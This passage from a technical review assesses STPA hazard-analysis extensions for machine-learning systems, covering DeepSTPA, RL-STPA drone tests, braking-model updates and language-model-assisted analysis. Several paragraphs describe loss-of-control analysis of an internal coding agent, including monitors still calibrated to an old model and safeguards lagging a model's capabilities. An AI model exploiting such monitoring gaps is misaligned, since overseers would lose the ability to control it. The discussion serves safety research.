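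This class is probably not unique to AI, although Rismani and colleagues call it that. Conventional software also receives updates, and people find new uses for old machines. But a programmer can usually list what changed between two versions of a hand-written program, whereas retraining can alter a model's behaviour in ways nobody chose. The class gives analysts a reason to look for such changes, but it does not show which parts of the analysis to repeat.

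The three studies show that the steps can fit very different systems, but they are weaker evidence that the results are complete. One author carried out all three analyses, and the co-authors reviewed them. The sources also varied, from a preliminary meeting and a published paper for the sepsis system to eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people for the image models. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the analyst and suggest that several analysts compare their lists.

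### Finding loss scenarios by experiment

Bowers and Thomas assume that an agent could do anything, which guards against surprises but leaves developers not knowing which surprises are likely or how to prevent them through training. In *RL-STPA*, published in April 2026, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues try to find out by testing the trained agent.

Some researchers argue that standard STPA needs control actions that an analyst can isolate and examine in context. A reinforcement-learning policy goes directly from observations to actions, with no separate modules for perception or planning, so an analyst would have to consider every combination of state and action at once. This quickly becomes impossible. Experiments can avoid this problem because they can reveal a dangerous condition even when nobody can explain the network's response to it.

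RL-STPA defines losses and hazards in the usual way but replaces the control structure with a breakdown of the mission into subtasks. The agent still trains on the whole mission, so it can learn behaviour that spans several phases. The analysts then test it on each subtask separately, using only the part of the reward function relevant to that subtask. They repeat the tests with disturbances such as sensor noise, slow actuators, fog and wind, and look for conditions associated with failure.

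The demonstration is a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. It must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and drop its payload within half a metre of the target. The agent trained for 20 million time steps. From its successful flights, Senczyszyn and colleagues identified three subtasks: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. Using only successful flights could leave out behaviour relevant to one of their hazards, failure to recover from an excessive manoeuvre, because these flights may contain few such recoveries.

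The published results cover obstacle avoidance. The drone starts on one side of a tree and has to reach a point on the other side. A penalty measures how far it intrudes on the minimum separation:

penalty = −5 × (0.25 − distance to the obstacle) / 0.25

It is zero at 0.25 metres and reaches five points at contact. The four unsafe control actions follow the standard table, with "obstacle avoidance" as the control action. The agent may fail to avoid an obstacle, swerve when there is none, react too late, or react too weakly. But "obstacle avoidance" is the analysts' name for a pattern of behaviour, not a command the network sends. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that "unsafe agent actions" might be a better term.

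The drone succeeded in all 20 runs with a single tree and no wind, and in 90% of runs with a cluster of three trees. Stronger wind had a much larger effect. The last column below gives the range of true success rates compatible with each result, using the exact binomial method and assuming 20 runs at every wind level.

| Wind speed | Success rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% | 83% to 100% |
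| 2.25 m/s | 100% | 83% to 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% | 75% to 99.9% |
| 9 m/s | 55% | 32% to 77% |
| 18 m/s | 40% | 19% to 64% |

The experiment clearly found a weakness, because nine failures in 20 runs at 9 m/s, against none in still air, are very unlikely to be due to chance. The result for three trees is less certain, because two failures in 20 could easily be due to chance.

Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most of the failures to avoidance that was sometimes too weak and, in wind, sometimes too strong. In standard STPA, this would be the unsafe control action, and the loss scenario would have to explain why it occurred. The tests identify the condition in which the network misjudges its response, but not why it does so. They acknowledge that their method finds correlations and that a true causal understanding remains limited.

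### What twenty runs can support

Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude from these results that the agent is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 m/s, with obstacles of the size it trained on. Twenty runs are too few to support that conclusion. A drone that succeeds in 19 of 20 runs could fail once in a thousand attempts or once in four. Even the perfect score in still air is compatible with a failure rate of about one in six.

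The team would need about 300 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the drone succeeds more than 99% of the time. That would probably have been feasible for one wind speed, given that training took 20 million time steps. Covering every combination of disturbances would not have been feasible, because the paper lists eight kinds, and testing five levels of each would require about 390,000 set-ups. Senczyszyn and colleagues propose sampling the most important regions more heavily, but the published tests vary only wind and the number of trees, and never combine three trees with wind.

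The conclusion has another problem, which more runs would not fix. Even in still air, where it completed every run, the drone came closer to the tree than the minimum separation. This is the first hazard on the paper's list, and the first system-level constraint forbids it. These flights are included in the success rate because the drone reached the other side. But STPA is a worst-case method, so a hazard is still a hazard when it causes no loss. By the paper's constraints, the agent was therefore not ready for deployment in any tested condition.

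### Feeding failures back into training

RL-STPA uses its findings to limit the conditions in which the agent may operate, such as by setting a maximum wind speed, and to guide developers in changing the training.

For the drone, Senczyszyn and colleagues decided that the agent had trained in too little wind. They added a training stage of three million time steps for each wind level, so that the agent could learn to handle gradually stronger gusts. They also changed the reward function to penalise flying too close to obstacles. The new agent then repeats the subtask tests, and the analysts revise the unsafe control actions and loss scenarios. The cycle continues until the remaining risk is low enough for the mission.

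This links hazards to retraining more directly in RL-STPA than in the standard steps, but it also creates a risk that developers train the agent for the test. If the added stages use the same wind speeds as the evaluation, the agent might score better only because it has learned those conditions, so the analysts would also need to test it at other speeds. The method also needs a clear stopping rule, and the drone study does not set a minimum success rate.

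Senczyszyn and colleagues leave the results of the retraining to future work. The paper therefore does not show whether the extra stages raised the 55% success rate at 9 m/s or made the agent worse at anything else, such as landing.

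## Where the approaches disagree and what the evidence shows

The approaches define losses and hazards in largely the same way, but they differ on what belongs in the control structure and therefore on which mistakes an analyst should be able to find.

### Training decisions as control actions

Qi and colleagues write that without the lifecycle loops, original STPA "cannot identify" unsafe control actions such as an incomplete reward function or a wrong hyperparameter. If they are right, analysts using standard STPA on a learned braking system will miss some of its most important hazards.

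The STPA Handbook does not support the word "cannot". Leveson and Thomas describe control as making purposeful decisions to achieve goals, and their examples include managers who assign priorities and airlines that issue operating procedures. A developer who sets the penalty for needless braking fits this description. One chapter applies STPA to a product development company, with project managers, system engineers and quality assurance staff as controllers. One weakness it finds is that project managers earn more credit for meeting the schedule than for safety. An analyst could add a training team as another controller without changing the method.

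An analyst whose control structure diagram includes only the car can still identify the reward function as a cause of an unsafe control action. In STPA's fourth step, one of the Handbook's standard explanations for an unsafe control action is that the specified control algorithm is flawed. For a learned controller, this explanation leads the analyst to ask what the developers rewarded.

The case for DeepSTPA is stronger as a criticism of how analysts use STPA than as a criticism of STPA itself. Only two of the 31 surveyed papers modelled development, and both used modified versions of STPA. The Handbook's chapter on organisations is mostly about budgets, schedules and skills, so it gives little help with data or rewards. Analysts who draw a training decision as a control action also have to ask all four UCA questions about it. These are good reasons to include the developers, whom analysts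 usually leave out, but they don't show that STPA can't include them.

DeepSTPA loses some of this benefit because of how it words its entries. Qi and colleagues list context as one of the four parts of an unsafe control action, but their entry "incomplete reward function design" doesn't include one. Adding a context could give a reviewer something specific to check, as in "The developer approves a reward function with no term for impact speed when the agent will face collisions it cannot avoid."

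The dispute would be easy to test by having one team use standard STPA, with the developers modeled as controllers, and another use DeepSTPA on the same system. If both teams found the reward and hyperparameter problems, DeepSTPA's lifecycle axis would be a useful reminder rather than a new capability.

### Whether a layer can control anything

The vertical axis is harder to defend. In STPA, a controller has a goal, a process model and usually some feedback about the results of its actions. A convolutional layer in a deployed network has none of these. It applies fixed weights to its input. Kernel size is even less like a control action, because a person chooses it before training and it stays the same afterwards. UCA-4, the oversized kernel, is therefore either a developer's decision, which belongs on the lifecycle axis, or a cause in a loss scenario.

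The Handbook lets analysts divide a controller into parts. In its aircraft example, they split the brake control unit into an autobrake controller and a hydraulic controller, each with its own responsibility. UniSTPA's modules also have their own responsibilities. In the braking agent, only the output stage comes close to having one, since it selects the command that goes to the brakes.

The case study offers little support for defending DeepSTPA on the grounds that the label hardly matters if the diagram leads to root causes. Leveson and Thomas argue similarly that mistakes about who controls whom usually have little effect on the results. But for UCA-5, the wrong Q-value estimate, Qi and colleagues list four causal scenarios that all concern training and don't identify a layer: poor generalisation, the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, a need for too many training samples,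 and rewards that come too rarely.

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained networks, might eventually do better. Even then, its findings would fit more naturally into STPA as feedback to someone who can act on them, such as a developer deciding whether to retrain the detector.

Commercial secrecy is another obstacle. Nouri, Berger and Törner interviewed 14 automotive safety experts for *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving* (2023). Twelve confirmed that carmakers and suppliers are not fully open with each other about technical details, and eleven said that a supplier's analysis should cover only its own subsystem. A carmaker that buys its detector may never see its layers, so only the supplier could analyse them.

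Researchers could test whether the layer diagram helps by training several detectors with known defects, such as an oversized kernel in one and too few pictures taken at dusk in another. They could then compare how often analysts find the defects with and without the diagram.

### Whether the extensions find more

Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA is more effective than STPA for learning-enabled systems. They base this on a comparison of six attributes:

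| Attribute | STPA | DeepSTPA |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards identified | Partially | Comprehensively |
| Causes identified | Partially | Comprehensively |
| Types of cause | Hardware, software | Hardware, software, ML model |
| Lifecycle phase | Operation | Development, operation |
| Time and cost | Low | High |
| Difficulty | Low | High |

Qi and colleagues give no counts in their comparison and do not explain how they decided that a list was comprehensive. The STPA results come from Sun, Li and Zio's analysis of a generic AEB system, while the DeepSTPA results concern the learned braking agent. The two analyses therefore differ in team, system and method, any of which could explain the different results.

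A larger diagram also produces more entries automatically. Qi and colleagues acknowledge this and call their result "non-surprising". The effect is especially clear in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which uses language models to carry out STPA. Its software creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and UCA type. In one analysis, the model filled all 156 slots without marking any as "not applicable", so a count like this mostly reflects the size of the diagram. The Handbook's fourth UCA type applies only to actions with a duration, so it would be surprising if every slot were applicable unless every action had a duration.

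Standard STPA has been tested better. In *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, Thomas and Van Houdt (2024) describe a project, sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration, in which specialists from aviation authorities and NASA applied STPA to real systems that had already been through the usual safety assessments. The specialists then compared their findings with safety events from operation that neither they nor the original teams had known about. They found real flaws that the original teams had missed. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had a similar result with instrumentation and control designs.

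Keeping the events hidden makes this better evidence than DeepSTPA's comparison. But Thomas co-wrote the Handbook, and the key findings are the participants' judgements rather than the number of flaws they found or false alarms they raised.

A longer list of risks may not be more accurate, because some of them may be false alarms. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (2021) compared STPA with two other systems-based methods on how consistent analysts were when they repeated an analysis and how well their results matched an external standard. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity. An extension of STPA that adds more control actions could easily have the same problem.

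Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*, applied both STPA and HAZOP to the same machine, which at least rules out differences between systems as an explanation for different results. A convincing test of DeepSTPA would also have two teams analyse the same learned AEB system in the same amount of time, without seeing a list of its known faults, and would penalise false alarms in the scoring.

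### Requirements that a system can fail

A longer analysis could still be worthwhile if it led to better requirements. For UCA-5, Qi and colleagues derive four:

- Use data augmentation, which adds variety to the training data.
- Balance exploration and exploitation.
- Include experience replay, so that the agent learns from stored experience.
- Shape the reward so that the agent receives useful signals more often.

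This advice is sensible for almost any reinforcement-learning project, but none of it defines what would count as failure. The design also already met the replay requirement, since Qi and colleagues include the replay buffer's configuration in their description of the training stage.

Some of the Handbook's example constraints are unfinished too. One requires an aircraft to start slowing down within "TBD seconds" of landing, which at least makes it obvious that someone has to supply a number. A requirement for a learned component needs more details, including the range of situations it covers, the acceptable failure rate and how many trials are enough to demonstrate that rate.

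The braking agent shows that this is feasible. It had no collisions in 10,000 trials at each setting with more than 1.5 seconds of warning, which supports a collision rate below about 0.03% at any one of those settings, with 95% confidence. That bound applies only to the simulated conditions, which left out people walking at an ordinary pace. Instead of asking for data augmentation, an analyst could set a testable requirement that the agent pass another 10,000 trials with pedestrians walking at 1 to 2 metres per second.

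Standard STPA could produce the same requirement from the vehicle's failure to brake, but DeepSTPA's environment-preparation stage gives the analyst a reason to look at how fast the simulated pedestrians moved.

### Using language models to reduce the work

Qi and colleagues rate standard STPA as "low" in time and cost, but that rating is only relative. The analyses of the XQ-58A and the Google service took days or months, and including training stages and layers adds more time. Analysts can limit the work by starting with the most serious losses, an approach that *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* supports. They can also have a language model draft much of the analysis.

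*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to help analyze an app that recommends hiking trails. The analysis covered 20 groups of stakeholders and 145 losses. The model generated 1,159 hazards from these losses in a few minutes, for less than two dollars. It then merged them into 50 under human supervision. The STPA Handbook recommends no more than about seven to ten hazards.

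Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a coding agent that an AI company uses internally in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. A language model wrote about 250 loss scenarios for a control structure with only three controllers. The researchers found these far too detailed, so they used a second instance of the model to group them into about 30.

In both studies, the model made entries easy to write but left people with a long list to judge. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4o, but the choice of model still matters. When *Who Analyses the Analyser?* ran standard STPA with models from five vendors, the models' thoroughness differed by more than a factor of three. Carlucci and colleagues also warn that a model's suggestions can skew which scenarios people consider. Language models therefore help with the time DeepSTPA takes, but they make length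 an even less useful measure of an analysis.

### Deploying a retrained braking model

An analysis describes a system at one point in time, but a learned component may change every few months. Suppose a carmaker finds that its AEB detector misses people who have fallen in the road, and retrains it with pictures of them. Deploying the new model is a control action, in which the release team is the controller and the cars already on the road are the controlled process.

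The table below applies the four UCA types to this decision. It is an original illustration and does not come from a published analysis.

| Type | Unsafe control action for "deploy the retrained braking model" |
|---|---|
| Not given | The team withholds the retrained model when cars on the road are missing people who have fallen |
| Given | The team deploys the retrained model when it detects crossing cyclists later than the old one did |
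| Wrong time or order | The team deploys the retrained model before validation at night is complete |
| Wrong duration | The team stops the rollout when half the cars still have the old fault |

The last row applies because rolling out an update across a fleet takes time. The first row is easy to forget, since a release process designed only to block bad updates could delay a necessary one.

In one loss scenario for the second row, the team looks only at the total number of errors. SMIRK's second network cut that total from 359 to 206 but missed more pedestrians, so a rule based on the total would have approved it. A better requirement is that the new model must perform at least as well as the old one on missed pedestrians and on false detections separately, and for each important group of road users.

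Most of the published methods use retraining as a response to the analysis but do not analyse retraining itself as an action. In UniSTPA, retraining follows the monitors' reports, and in *RL-STPA* it is a countermeasure. PHASE includes changing capabilities among its loss scenarios. DeepSTPA draws an arrow from evaluation to deployment, but none of its five published unsafe control actions (UCAs) concerns that step.

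*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* is an exception because its control structure includes the data scientists who upgrade or downgrade the language model or change its prompts. They might upgrade too early because they trust the new version without checking how it works with the rest of the app, or act too late because they have more data than they can handle.

Carlucci and colleagues address updates through the hazard that safeguards do not match the deployed model's capabilities or autonomy. Their constraints require the company to detect a mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. But their table of unsafe control actions does not include deploying or updating a model. It covers actions such as stopping the agent, changing its permissions and writing code.

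The update scenario came instead from FRAM, a method for studying how ordinary variations in work can combine to cause harm. In this scenario, a new model changes the agent's behaviour overnight while the monitors are still calibrated to the old one. Carlucci and colleagues also reviewed published safety frameworks and found a named role with the authority to expand deployment before a full audit, but none with the authority to reduce it. They modelled a generic company from public documents, so they do not claim that these problems occur at any particular developer.

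The same mismatch could affect SMIRK, a braking system. If developers retrained only its pedestrian detector, the second network would still compare images with the old training data and might reject the fallen pedestrians that the update was supposed to detect.

The carmaker then has to decide how much of the hazard analysis to repeat. Leveson and Thomas suggest recording the assumptions behind a design and monitoring whether they remain true. They describe a chemical company that, in the 1970s, judged a catalyst to be inert. The catalyst's composition and manufacture later changed, and two explosions followed. The company's engineers still treated it as inert when they designed a new plant, which had a serious accident involving the catalyst.

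For the AEB system, one assumption might be that the detector reports pedestrians at a distance of at least 17 metres. The team could test this after every update and, if it no longer held, repeat the parts of the analysis that depend on it. This test would miss changes in behaviour that no assumption covered, so the team would also need broader tests.

The losses, the hazards and the UCAs for "brake" should survive most updates because they describe the car and the road. Loss scenarios about training data need review after each update, and a layer diagram needs redrawing if the architecture changes. RL-STPA's test results apply only to the policy tested, although a team could largely automate the repeat tests. Suppliers add to the work because, as Nouri and colleagues point out, an analysis that shows everyone's components in full requires everyone to check their own parts after each change.

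These are predictions, because the published results for DeepSTPA, UniSTPA and RL-STPA each cover only one version of a model. A carmaker could test the predictions by repeating its hazard analysis after a real update and publishing which entries changed.
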